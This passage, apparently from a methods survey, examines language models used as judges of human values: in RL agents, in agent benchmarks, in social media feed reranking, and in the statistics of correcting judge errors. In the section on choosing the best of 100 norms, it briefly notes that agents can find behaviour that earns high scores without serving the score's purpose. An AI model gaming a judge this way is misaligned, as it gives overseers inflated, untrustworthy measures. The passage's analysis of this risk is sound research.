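The best objection is that a community rarely has a single view. Epstein and colleagues gave all their raters the same training, and the raters still agreed only weakly. If a hospital's doctors write its definition of autonomy, the judge will apply the doctors' view as if it were the whole hospital's, and the results will not reflect the views of patients who disagree.

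Without a written definition that patients can read and dispute, a judge still uses somebody's meaning, one it absorbed in training. The designer can also test whether people share a written definition by having community members label the same cases with and without it. If the definition doesn't improve their agreement, the community probably needs more than one definition.

Models can still have difficulty following a community's definition of a value. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* reports that models did better on labelling tasks when their own concept was closer to the task's definition, with a partial correlation of 0.41. This is only an association, but it suggests that judges may be least accurate for communities whose meaning is furthest from the model's default, which are also the communities with the most to gain from having their own judge.

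Asking a model to answer as a member of the community looks riskier than giving it a definition. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave models about 1,200 personas based on World Values Survey respondents and had them discuss topics such as retirement age. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset. Removing demographic details from the personas helped some models. The study tested personas in debate, not as judges, but a designer has little reason to write "you are a retired farmer from Peru" when the prompt could state what the farmer means by fairness.

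### One judge that reports the spread

Alternatively, a single judge can estimate how people's views are distributed, for instance that 60% would say the family meeting promotes autonomy and 40% would say it demotes it. This suits a norm that covers several communities. It also distinguishes a case that divides people from one that everybody considers neutral.

Running one model repeatedly is a poor way to get this distribution. GPT-4's five answers gave some indication of human disagreement, since they varied more on the VKontakte posts that divided the experts. But they varied much less than the experts' answers, so a designer who relied on them would greatly overestimate how much people agree. The distribution has to come from people, or from a model tested against the actual spread of people's answers.

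A more basic objection is that every distribution has to be drawn from some population. A worldwide sample would give almost no weight to what a small community means by autonomy. To sample locally instead, the designer must first decide whose views count, which is the same decision required to give a community its own judge.

Defenders of the spread can accept this and store each group's scores separately. The designer then calculates the degree of alignment for each group. If a norm scores +0.3 by one community's meaning of autonomy and −0.1 by another's, both communities can see who has reason to object, which the average of +0.1 would hide. Somebody still has to choose the groups, but others can regroup the stored scores and see whether the result changes.

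This makes the two remedies easier to reconcile when a system's members are known. The designer can write a definition with each community, run a judge with each definition, and report the range of results. This is an easier task for the model than guessing what a whole population thinks, and the communities at each end of the range can correct the definitions behind their results.

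## Judges used inside agents and social media feeds

Mislabeling one text in a test lowers a judge's F1 slightly, but the same mistake in a running system can change which action an agent takes or which posts a person reads. Researchers have built both agents and feeds that use such judges, mostly with models that are now old.

### From a score to a reward or a filter

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more of it. A designer can add a judge at two points. In the first design, the judge scores what the agent has just done, and the score becomes part of the reward:

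reward = task reward + weight × judge's score

In the second design, the judge filters actions by scoring each one before the agent takes it. The system then blocks low-scoring actions or makes them less likely. A filter can prevent harm while the agent is still learning, whereas a reward only discourages an action after the agent has tried it.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) describes an early judge for agents in text games. A small language model trained on everyday moral judgements read each action as a short sentence beginning with "I" and scored how immoral it was. The researchers applied a fixed threshold to the scores to reduce noise, so the agent's training used only whether a score was above it. Training would therefore treat stealing an apple the same as burning down a house if both scored above the threshold.

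In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) used GPT-3.5 as a judge both to shape an agent's reward and to steer it away from bad moves. The agent earned 100 points for collecting a key and reaching an exit in a small grid world. GPT-3.5 scored the consequence of touching each object from −10 to 10, and the score became part of the reward. Before each move, the agent also checked the four neighbouring cells and avoided bad ones with a probability that depended on the score. For example, breaking a vase scored −3, so the agent avoided it 30% of the time while exploring.

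The agent trained with the judge never broke a vase placed on its shortest route, while an agent trained without the judge broke it in 215 of 300 test runs. But the second agent had no reason to avoid the vase, and a designer could have written the −3 score by hand. A score of −1 or −9 would probably have led to the same detour, so the result only confirms that GPT-3.5 was right to make the score negative.

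A second world shows why intensity matters. One route to the exit required breaking ten vases, and the other required killing a person. Killing a person scored −10, the lowest possible score, while breaking ten vases scored −30 in total. An agent that maximised the total would therefore kill the person. The alignment formula has the same weakness because it also adds up scores with a fixed minimum. If two paths are equally long, ten transitions at −0.3 on one path count three times as heavily against a norm as a single transition at −1 on the other.

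Wang's solution was to have GPT-3.5 also compare whole routes and slightly raise the value of each action on the route it preferred. GPT-3.5 preferred ten broken vases to one death, and by the end of the experiment the agent no longer took the lethal route. It's unclear how much the comparisons contributed, because Wang reports that the agent mostly took the vase route before they began.

In a third environment, the objects were a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes. When the prompt described a public place, the agent went for the hamburger and avoided the other two. When it described a private place, the agent went for all three. GPT-3.5 was right that showering at home is appropriate, but using that judgement as a reward encouraged the agent to shower on its way to the exit. A designer who only wants to prevent harm could set positive scores to zero.

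Wang compared GPT-3.5's scores with those of 15 people on the events in these worlds. The scores matched the human average or fell within the range of people's answers, except for eating in public, which some people imagined happening on a bus and others in a restaurant. This is a very small check, and a score can fall within a wide range without being close to the average.

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), language models learn to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and part of their reward is a score from 0 to 4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives to their moral reasoning. The paper acknowledges that nobody has validated this judge against human moral judgements. Part of the score depends on whether the reasoning supports the action, but a model can also earn points for reasoning that sounds principled.

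### Combining five ethical theories

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, didn't want to rely on a single moral theory. Their system, AMULED, works in four steps:

1. An agent learns its main task without any ethical reward.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads a description of the current state and answers from the viewpoint of five kinds of ethics: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties), virtue, care and social justice. For each one, it divides a total belief of 1 among the possible actions.
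3. A formula combines the five sets of beliefs into one number per action. It gives less weight to a theory that conflicts with the others.
4. The agent trains further, with the combined number as its reward and a penalty for straying from its original behaviour.

In the last step, the agent no longer receives its original task reward. A penalty keeps it close to what it has already learned. GPT-4o-mini's prompt also describes the main task, so the model's beliefs can favour actions that serve that task.

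To measure conflict between two sets of beliefs, p and q, the system uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H((p + q) / 2) − H(p) / 2 − H(q) / 2

H is entropy, which is high when belief is spread evenly over the actions and zero when it all falls on one action. The divergence is zero if the two theories agree completely.

The system then combines the weighted beliefs with Dempster's rule. If every belief concerns a single action, this rule multiplies the beliefs and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and all five theories put 0.6 on the same one. The combined belief is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or about 0.88. That increase in confidence would make sense if the five beliefs were independent, but they all come from one model reading one description. If GPT-4o-mini misunderstands the scene, it may repeat the error for all five theories, and the rule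 will then increase confidence in that error.

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED in two environments adapted from *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). In the first, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. The grid also contains five crying babies, who calm down if the robot passes through their cells, and six sleeping babies, who wake up if it passes through theirs. In the second, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers by driving through their positions.

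| Agent | Fetching milk | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | Takes a short route and ignores the babies | Avoids collisions well but doesn't try to rescue anyone |
| Hand-written ethical reward | Best with the babies | Rescues the most, with many collisions and lane changes |
| Simulated human feedback | Worse than AMULED | About 10 rescues and 4 collisions |
| AMULED | Near-perfect with the babies, but not always on an ideal path | More rescues than with simulated human feedback, fewer than with the hand-written reward |

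The judge's better driving result may partly reflect how the hand-written reward was set, with 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane. A designer who saw the collisions could lower the 400 and try again. The "human" feedback came from programs that followed ethical rules, so AMULED's advantage over that feedback doesn't show that AMULED does better than feedback from real people.

Dubey and colleagues measured success by counting babies, rescues and collisions. This is a strength of the study because the counts don't depend on GPT-4o-mini, so they can reveal its mistakes. In the milk task, the model sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right, wrote that waking the baby would be wrong, and still recommended going right to get closer to the milk, even though going up would have brought the robot just as close. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better.

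The wording of the judge's role also affected the results. When the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a "moral" agent, without naming theories, the robot woke more babies and calmed fewer. In the driving task, the consequentialist version favoured inaction and rescued fewer people than the others.

AMULED's numbers wouldn't work as a value function for a norm. They add up to 1 across the available actions, so the least bad of four harmful actions can still get a high number. Each number also combines all moral considerations, so it can't show which value an action promotes. Dubey and colleagues leave testing with people and ethicists to future work and recommend the system only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

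### Scoring what agents do

A judge can also score an agent's behaviour without influencing it. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task contains a hidden conflict between two values, taken from 28 psychological lists, including Schwartz's. The judge reads the trajectory, the record of everything the agent did during a task.

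Each task comes with two model trajectories, one that favours each value, and a scoring guide based on them. The guide has several questions for each value, and it describes the behaviour that earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each question. An agent's adherence to a value in one task is:

adherence = scale × Σ(weight × points) / (2 × Σ weight)

If three questions have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the agent earns 2, 1 and 0 points, it gets 5 of 8 possible weighted points, or 6.25 out of 10. Dong and colleagues also compare the two adherence scores in each task to rank the values by priority.

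Psychologists reviewed every environment, every task and both model trajectories, proofread every scoring guide, and rewrote questions they considered unsound. Dong and colleagues also validated the judge separately and had experts audit its scoring. The reviews of the guides are good evidence that the questions are sensible, but only comparing the judge's scores with people's can establish that it answers them as a person would. The model trajectories offer an easy first test, since the judge should give each one a higher score for the value it favours. Ordinary trajectories would be harder to score because they are less one-sided.

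The questions cover what an agent pays attention to, how it interprets the evidence and what it does. The score therefore measures how far the agent's behaviour leans towards a value, which comes closer to measuring promotion of that value than a test on text does. But an agent could still earn points for checking the privacy settings even if it then leaked the data.

The benchmark's results also show how a shared judge can complicate a comparison. Dong and colleagues tested 14 models and found similar profiles. On Schwartz's values, for example, the models' average adherence ranged only from 5.16 to 6.17. The benchmark's design may partly explain this narrow range. If the scale runs to 10 and an agent fully serves one value at the expense of the other, its average for the task is 5, whichever value it chose. The rankings are better evidence of similarity, and security was among the top three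 values for 10 of the 14 models. But if the judge scored security slightly too high, it would raise that value for all 14 models and make them look more alike.

### Reranking social media feeds

Experiments on social media feeds come closest to testing whether a model's scores relate to real effects on people. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship.

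People first scored the posts, and their scores agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895). In an online experiment with 1,380 American partisans, moving high-scoring posts down a prepared feed reduced hostility to the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with a feed ranked by engagement. Removing and replacing the posts reduced it by 0.20. GPT-4 then scored the posts from written definitions, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ones. In a further experiment with 558 people, moving posts down based on GPT-4's scores again reduced hostility by 0.25 standard deviations.

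Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, took the method to people's own feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The study included 1,256 participants who installed a browser extension. After a three-day baseline, the extension reranked the feeds of those in the treatment groups for a week:

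1. It intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before they appeared.
2. A small model picked out the political posts.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a yes-or-no question about each of the eight signs.
4. The system flagged posts with at least four signs.
5. In one experiment, it pushed flagged posts further down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra ones from the feeds of participants with the same political leaning.

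The control groups kept their original feeds. The first experiment reduced exposure to flagged posts by 91%, and the second increased it by 23%. All outcomes in the table are on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
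| Warmth, while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Writing in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth after their study to about three years of change in American polarisation. Northeastern University summarises the effect as about two points warmer or cooler. The intervals are wide, and the effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in time on X, reposts or likes.

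The language model judged whether posts *express* partisan animosity and the other signs. The experiment separately tested whether reading them *promotes* animosity by measuring how people felt. Researchers rarely combine a language model's scores of what posts express with a direct test of the posts' effect on people.

### What an effect on users says about the judge

There is less evidence about this judge's accuracy than about its effects. Piccardi and colleagues rely on Jia and colleagues for evidence that the judge agrees with people, but that agreement was measured with GPT-4, and the field experiment used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The live system also counted a sign as absent if the model took longer than eight seconds to answer. The definition of biased evaluation of facts is very broad and can include discussing "a controversial issue with a certain political stance".

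An effect on users doesn't prove that the judge's labels were right. Suppose a feed has 100 posts, 20 of which are truly hostile. Judge A flags exactly those 20. Judge B flags the same 20 and another 40 that are harmless. Pushing the flagged posts out of sight removes every hostile post in both cases. If the harmless posts have no effect on readers, both judges produce the same increase in warmth, although B is wrong about two-thirds of the posts it flags.

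Adding flagged posts would reveal the difference between A and B. Every post that A adds is hostile, but only a third of B's are, so B should cool people's feelings about a third as much as A does. So both adding and hiding posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did, tells us more than only hiding them. But we can't calculate precision or recall from their results without knowing how much one hostile post cools a reader's feelings.

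The effect could also come from seeing less political content, rather than less hostility. The system flagged only political posts, so moving them down reduced both. The control groups' feeds stayed in their original order, so they don't separate the two explanations. A third group could have had the same number of unflagged political posts moved down. If that group's feelings had warmed just as much, the judge's scores would have added nothing beyond identifying political posts.

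An effect on how people felt rules out some failures of the judge. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged political posts at random and the amount of politics made no difference, neither experiment should have changed people's feelings. A null result would have been harder to interpret, because a week of hostile posts could have no lasting effect even if the judge labeled hostility perfectly.

Jia and colleagues have better evidence on the labels because they ran similar experiments with human scores and with GPT-4's scores. Both found an effect of 0.25, which suggests that GPT-4's disagreements with people didn't matter much for ranking that feed. But the GPT-4 experiment had only 558 participants. Even if they had all been in just two groups, the 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.42, so GPT-4's scores could have worked much worse than the human ones, or better.

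### Choosing the best of 100

In all of these systems, people choose the norms, and the judge's scores change only an agent's behaviour or the order of a feed. A natural next step would be to replace the Gini coefficient with a judge in Montes and Sierra's search for the best tax rules. The search would propose many sets of rules, simulate each one, have the judge score the results and keep the sets that score highest.

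Using a judge's scores to choose a norm requires a more accurate judge than measuring a norm that somebody has already chosen. Even if the judge's errors are random and average zero across all norms, the norm with the highest score is more likely to be one that the judge overrated, so its score will be too high on average.

As an invented example, suppose a designer has 100 candidate norms whose true effects on fairness are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of the 100 would have a true effect of about 0.25 on average. The judge scores each norm with a random, normally distributed error, and the designer picks the norm with the highest score.

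| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Winner's average score | Winner's average true effect | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The winning norm looks better as the judge's error increases. With an error of 0.20, it appears more than twice as good as the best norm available, but its true effect is less than half as large as that norm's. The search still does better than picking a norm at random, which would have an average true effect of 0. The designer would be wrong to report the winner's score as its degree of alignment.

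Averaging repeated scores reduces random errors, but not a consistent bias towards certain norms. Suppose the judge scores 95 of 100 candidate norms perfectly, and the best of these has a true effect of 0.3. The other five have no effect, but the judge gives each of them 0.5 because their descriptions are full of praise for fairness. The judge's average error is only 0.025, which would look excellent in a test. But one of those five norms will always score highest, so the designer will adopt a norm that has no effect.

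A larger search makes this worse, because it is more likely to include a norm that the judge badly overrates. Reinforcement learning is also a kind of search, in which an agent tries thousands of behaviours and repeats those that score well. Agents trained this way sometimes find behaviour that earns a high score without serving the purpose of the score.

Rakshit and colleagues built a system that uses ValueJudge to check advice against a target set of values and has a model rewrite the advice if it doesn't match. They report that rewriting the final advice improves alignment more reliably than correcting the reasoning behind it. But their alignment measure also relies on ValueJudge, so some of the gain could come from drafts that suit the judge without fitting the values any better, which can happen even with a few retries. People who hadn't seen the judge's labels could check this by scoring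 how well the advice fits the values before and after the rewrite.

Suppose a system keeps rewriting a draft until the judge accepts it, and 20% of its drafts match the target. The judge accepts 90% of the matching drafts and 15% of the others, so it classifies 86% of all drafts correctly. But for every 100 drafts, it accepts 18 that match and 12 that don't, so 40% of the final answers will be wrong.

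AMULED's penalty for straying from the original behaviour can limit the problem by keeping the agent from moving too far in search of high scores. It also keeps the agent from finding better behaviour very different from what it already does.

A designer can also check the winner with evidence that the search didn't use, which in the tax model could be the Gini coefficient. For a value without a formula, people could judge the top ten candidates without seeing the scores. A second language model is cheaper, but it may overrate the same descriptions. If the budget covers only 50 human labels, most of them should go to the highest-scoring candidates, because a random sample of 50 from the example above would include only two or three of the five norms that the judge overrates.

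## What judge errors do to a numerical measure of alignment

The degree of alignment averages a score over every transition on many paths. Some of a judge's mistakes average out, but others remain in the result in full, and some reverse the order of two norms. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

### Scoring states or scoring transitions

Suppose a judge scores how fair each state is from 0 to 1, and the designer uses the difference between neighbouring scores as the preference. We can write the judge's score for a state s as v(s) + b + e(s), where v(s) is the true fairness, b is a constant bias and e(s) is any other error. As with the gap function in the grain example, the scores in between cancel along a path, so the average over l transitions is:

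average = [v(last) − v(first) + e(last) − e(first)] / l

The bias also cancels, so only the errors at the two end states remain. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average has a standard deviation of √2 × σ / l.

Now suppose the judge scores each transition directly, and each score is the true gain plus a constant bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging the scores over a path of l transitions leaves the bias at b, however long the path is. If the random errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average falls to σ / √l.

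In this example, fairness rises steadily over four transitions and each judge has a bias of +0.10:

| | Scores | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | States: 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Judge that scores states | States: 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Judge that scores transitions | Transitions: 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 |

A judge that scores every transition too high or too low by the same amount can change the sign of a norm's alignment score without changing how the norms rank. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) compares two driving norms for safety. Always driving slowly scores 0 because the car stays safe, and driving fast scores about −0.22 because some paths end in an accident. If a judge added 0.25 to every transition, the scores would be +0.25 and about +0.03. Both norms would look aligned with safety, but the gap between them would still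 be about 0.22.

Scoring states and taking differences is usually safer, but all paths often begin in the same state. If the judge scores that state once, any error in the score affects every path in the same direction, and sampling more paths doesn't reduce it. The error cancels when the designer compares two norms whose paths start from the same state and uses the same score for it.

The bias also has to be the same across the whole scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges rating answer quality often gave the better answer more than 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less. A judge that grouped its fairness scores this closely would record little change even when fairness improved a lot.

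Finally, the bias cancels only if the designer takes differences. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, scored equality in a repeated prisoner's dilemma using only the state after each transition. Their function is 1 − 2 × |x − y| / (x + y), where x and y are the players' total winnings. They used only the later state because the game starts from perfect equality, so they cared more about the gap that opened up later than about the change at each step. If a judge supplied that score instead of the formula, the average would include the judge's full bias.

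### Errors that repeat

The σ / √l result assumes that the judge makes a fresh, independent error on each transition. In a simulation, the same kinds of transition come up again and again, and a judge that misreads one of them will probably misread it every time. Suppose kind k makes up a share wₖ of all transitions and the judge's error on it is eₖ. The error in the average is then:

error = Σₖ wₖ × eₖ

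The number of paths doesn't appear in this formula. With 20 equally common kinds whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average is typically off by 0.2 / √20, or about 0.045. A designer who sampled 10,000 paths of ten transitions and treated all 100,000 errors as independent would report an error of about 0.0006.

Asking the judge again doesn't help much because its errors are correlated across ratings, as they are across models in a panel. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models check answers to reasoning questions, with ten ratings per item. On the main set of questions, ratings of the same item had a correlation between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

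Using different models helps more, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so choosing more accurate judges may not make them more independent. None of these experiments tested value scores, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

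Repeated errors also affect comparisons between norms. If transitions of kind k make up a share w₁ₖ of all transitions under the first norm and w₂ₖ under the second, and the judge's error on that kind is eₖ, the error in the norms' relative alignment is Σₖ (w₁ₖ − w₂ₖ) × eₖ. Errors on kinds that are equally common under both norms cancel, so the remaining error comes from kinds that are more common under one norm, which are the ones the designer wants to compare.

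### Yes-or-no labels

Many judges give labels instead of numbers. Suppose a judge answers yes or no to "does this transition promote fairness?", and the true share of transitions that do is p. The judge's sensitivity (Se) is another name for its recall, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of the other transitions that it labels no. The yes labels include correct ones from the promoting transitions and false ones from the rest, so the share of yes labels is:

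q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of 0.48, which matches the overall recall of Value Lens on the ValueEval sentences, and a specificity of 0.90, which is an invented figure.

| | True share | Correct yes labels | False yes labels | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First norm | 0.30 | 0.144 | 0.070 | 0.214 |
| Second norm | 0.20 | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.176 |

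The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.038. Rearranging the formula explains why:

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

The first term is the same for both norms, so it drops out of the difference. The second multiplies the true difference by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.38 here. The smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance, so the designer would need about six times as many transitions to detect it as with a perfect judge. The errors also distort each norm's share. A norm that never promoted fairness would still score 0.10, and norms with a true share above about 0.16 would score too low.

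*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues from the same formula that designers should choose judges by J, not F1. In one of its cases, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85 has a J of 0.61, while another with 0.57 and 0.92 has a J of 0.49. The second judge has a slightly higher F1, 0.47 against 0.45, although it would shrink real differences more. F1 also changes with how common yes cases are in the test data.

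Labels that include direction add another kind of error. Suppose the judge scores promoting transitions +1, demoting ones −1 and the rest 0. For promoting and demoting transitions alike, it misses a share m and reverses the direction of a share r, and it never marks a neutral transition. A promoting transition then averages (1 − m − r) − r, so the whole alignment score shrinks by this factor:

1 − m − 2r

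A reversed label changes the measured degree of alignment twice as much as a missed one. A judge that misses 30% of the labels and reverses 10% halves the measured degree. If the judge reversed more than half of its labels on these transitions, the sign of the result would flip.

### When the ranking flips

The gap shrinks without changing direction only if the error rates are the same for both norms, and they may well differ. For example, the first norm could be a quiet change to how an app assigns tasks, while the second requires volunteers to explain in each message how they are being fair. A judge that responds to talk of fairness would detect a larger share of the second norm's successes than of the first's.

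Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.40 for the first norm and 0.70 for the second, with a specificity of 0.90 for both. The true shares are still 0.30 and 0.20.

- First norm: 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.19
- Second norm: 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.22

The worse norm now looks better. With equal specificity, this happens whenever the second norm's J is more than 1.5 times the first's, because the first norm's true share is 1.5 times the second's. If the sensitivity for the first norm is 0.40, a sensitivity above 0.55 for the second reverses the ranking. A larger simulation would only make the designer more confident in the wrong ranking.

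Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in real data, though for answers to biology questions rather than values. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 0.048, but two language-model judges rated it less accurate by 0.127 and 0.115, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09 and 0.18), but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38 and 0.53).

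### Correcting the result

If the designer knows the judge's error rates, the formula for q can be solved for the true share:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example with equal error rates, the first norm's 0.214 becomes (0.214 − 0.10) / 0.38 = 0.30, the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction. Epidemiologists have long used it for imperfect medical tests. People label a sample, the designer estimates Se and Sp from it, and the interval allows for uncertainty in those estimates and in q. Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the estimates, so the correction works poorly when J is small.

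The alternative is to estimate the judge's average error directly. In Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the basic estimate of an average is:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled items

The method doesn't require the judge to be accurate, but a better judge gives a narrower interval. A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict human scores poorly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased.

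Suppose people label 200 random transitions under the first norm, 60 of which promote fairness, and the judge labels a practically unlimited number. For each method, the table gives the approximate margin of a 95% interval around the true share of 0.30.

| Method | Judge with Se 0.48, Sp 0.90 | Judge with Se 0.90, Sp 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.064 | ±0.064 |
| Inverting the error rates | ±0.135 | ±0.040 |
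| Prediction-powered, full weight | ±0.065 | ±0.035 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±0.058 | ±0.034 |

With the weaker judge, inverting the error rates is much worse than ignoring the judge, and the best method helps only as much as labelling about 44 more transitions by hand. With the better judge, the gain is the same as from labelling about 500 more.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, if the labelled items are a random subset, the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than the estimate made by inverting the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues worked out when inverting the error rates beats using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even at the most favourable true share. None of the seven judges they tested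 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The prediction-powered method also works on numerical scores, so a designer can apply it to the degree of alignment without converting scores to yes or no. Suppose a judge's average over 10,000 paths of ten transitions is +0.08. People score one random transition from each of 200 random paths, and on those transitions the judge's scores are 0.05 too high on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.4. The corrected alignment is +0.03, with an interval from about −0.03 to +0.09. Narrowing the margin to ±0.02 would take about 1,500 human scores, no matter how many paths the judge has scored.

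Taking one transition per path keeps the labelled items independent. If people score several transitions from the same path, errors on that path are likely to be related, so the interval has to be calculated with the path as the unit.

### What has to carry over

Both corrections assume that something the designer learns from the labelled items also holds for the rest. Inverting the error rates requires Se and Sp to be the same in both sets, but p can differ. The prediction-powered method requires the average gap between people's labels and the judge's to be the same in both sets, which usually isn't true if p differs.

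In the example with equal error rates, the judge understates the first norm's share by 0.086. If the designer adds 0.086 to the second norm's 0.176, the result is 0.262 instead of the correct 0.20. Inverting the error rates would give the correct share, which is Lee and colleagues' main reason for preferring that method despite its larger variance.

Both methods fail if the judge's sensitivity differs between the norms and the labels come only from the first. Applying the first norm's error rates of 0.40 and 0.90 to both norms gives corrected shares of 0.30 and 0.40, which increases the second norm's false lead from 0.03 to 0.10. The prediction-powered correction gives 0.30 and 0.33, also in the wrong order. Correcting with shared error rates had the same effect in Fiedler's biology results, moving the estimates from −0.127 and −0.115 to −0.330 and −0.218.

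The safest solution is to label a random sample from each norm and correct each result separately. This takes more labeling, but the designer needs labels from both norms anyway to check whether the error rates differ. The corrected results can still be inaccurate. For the biology questions, separate prediction-powered corrections got the direction right but estimated the difference as 0.13 to 0.15, when it was actually 0.048, and most of the intervals did not contain the true value.

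The designer should also use fresh labels to correct the results, because the judge's error will look too small on any labels used to improve the prompt.

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, which is a big assumption for values. A correction moves the judge's average towards the labelers' average, so the corrected number reflects what the labelers mean by fairness.

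Correcting an average does not correct the individual scores behind it. Zhang and Martinez found that when J was small, a labelled subset improved estimates of the overall share but not the classification of individual items. An agent that uses the judge to choose its next action would therefore gain little from the correction.

### Averaging "mild" and "strong"

The numbers that a designer assigns to labels such as "mild support" and "strong support" can determine which norm ranks highest. In this example, strong support counts as 1, neutral as 0, and mild resistance as the negative of mild support.

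| Norm | Strong support | Mild support | Neutral | Mild resistance | Average if mild = 0.5 | Average if mild = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| B | 30% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.44 |

B scores higher than A if mild support is worth less than 0.6, and lower if it is worth more. C scores higher than both under any values that keep the labels in order, because at every label, the share of C's transitions with that label or a better one is at least as high as A's and B's. Neither A nor B has this advantage over the other, since B has more strong support but A has more support overall.

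Several measures depend only on the order of the labels, not on the spacing between them. The designer can report the share of transitions at or above each label, the share that promotes the value minus the share that demotes it, or the median label. Each of these discards some information. For example, the median is "mild support" for both A and C, so it doesn't show C's advantage.

Designers sometimes discard the distances between outcomes on purpose. Montes and Sierra scored personal gain in the prisoner's dilemma by ranking the four possible rewards and giving them equally spaced scores from −1 to 1. This loses nothing, because the rewards are 0, 3, 6 and 9, which are already equally spaced. If the top reward were 30, the score would still rise by the same amount from 6 to 30 as from 0 to 3.

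Instead of assuming a spacing, a designer can estimate one. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, which allows for strict and lenient judges. Applied to norms, it would say:

log odds of label k over the label below it = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how far the norm promotes the value, δ is how hard it is for a given item to earn a high label, α is the judge's severity and τₖ is the threshold for that step. The thresholds don't have to be equally spaced. The paper warns that treating ordered labels as ordinary numbers can reverse estimated effects, and that more data doesn't fix this. But the model gives each judge one level of severity, so if a judge is stricter with one norm than with another, that will appear in θ as a difference between the norms.

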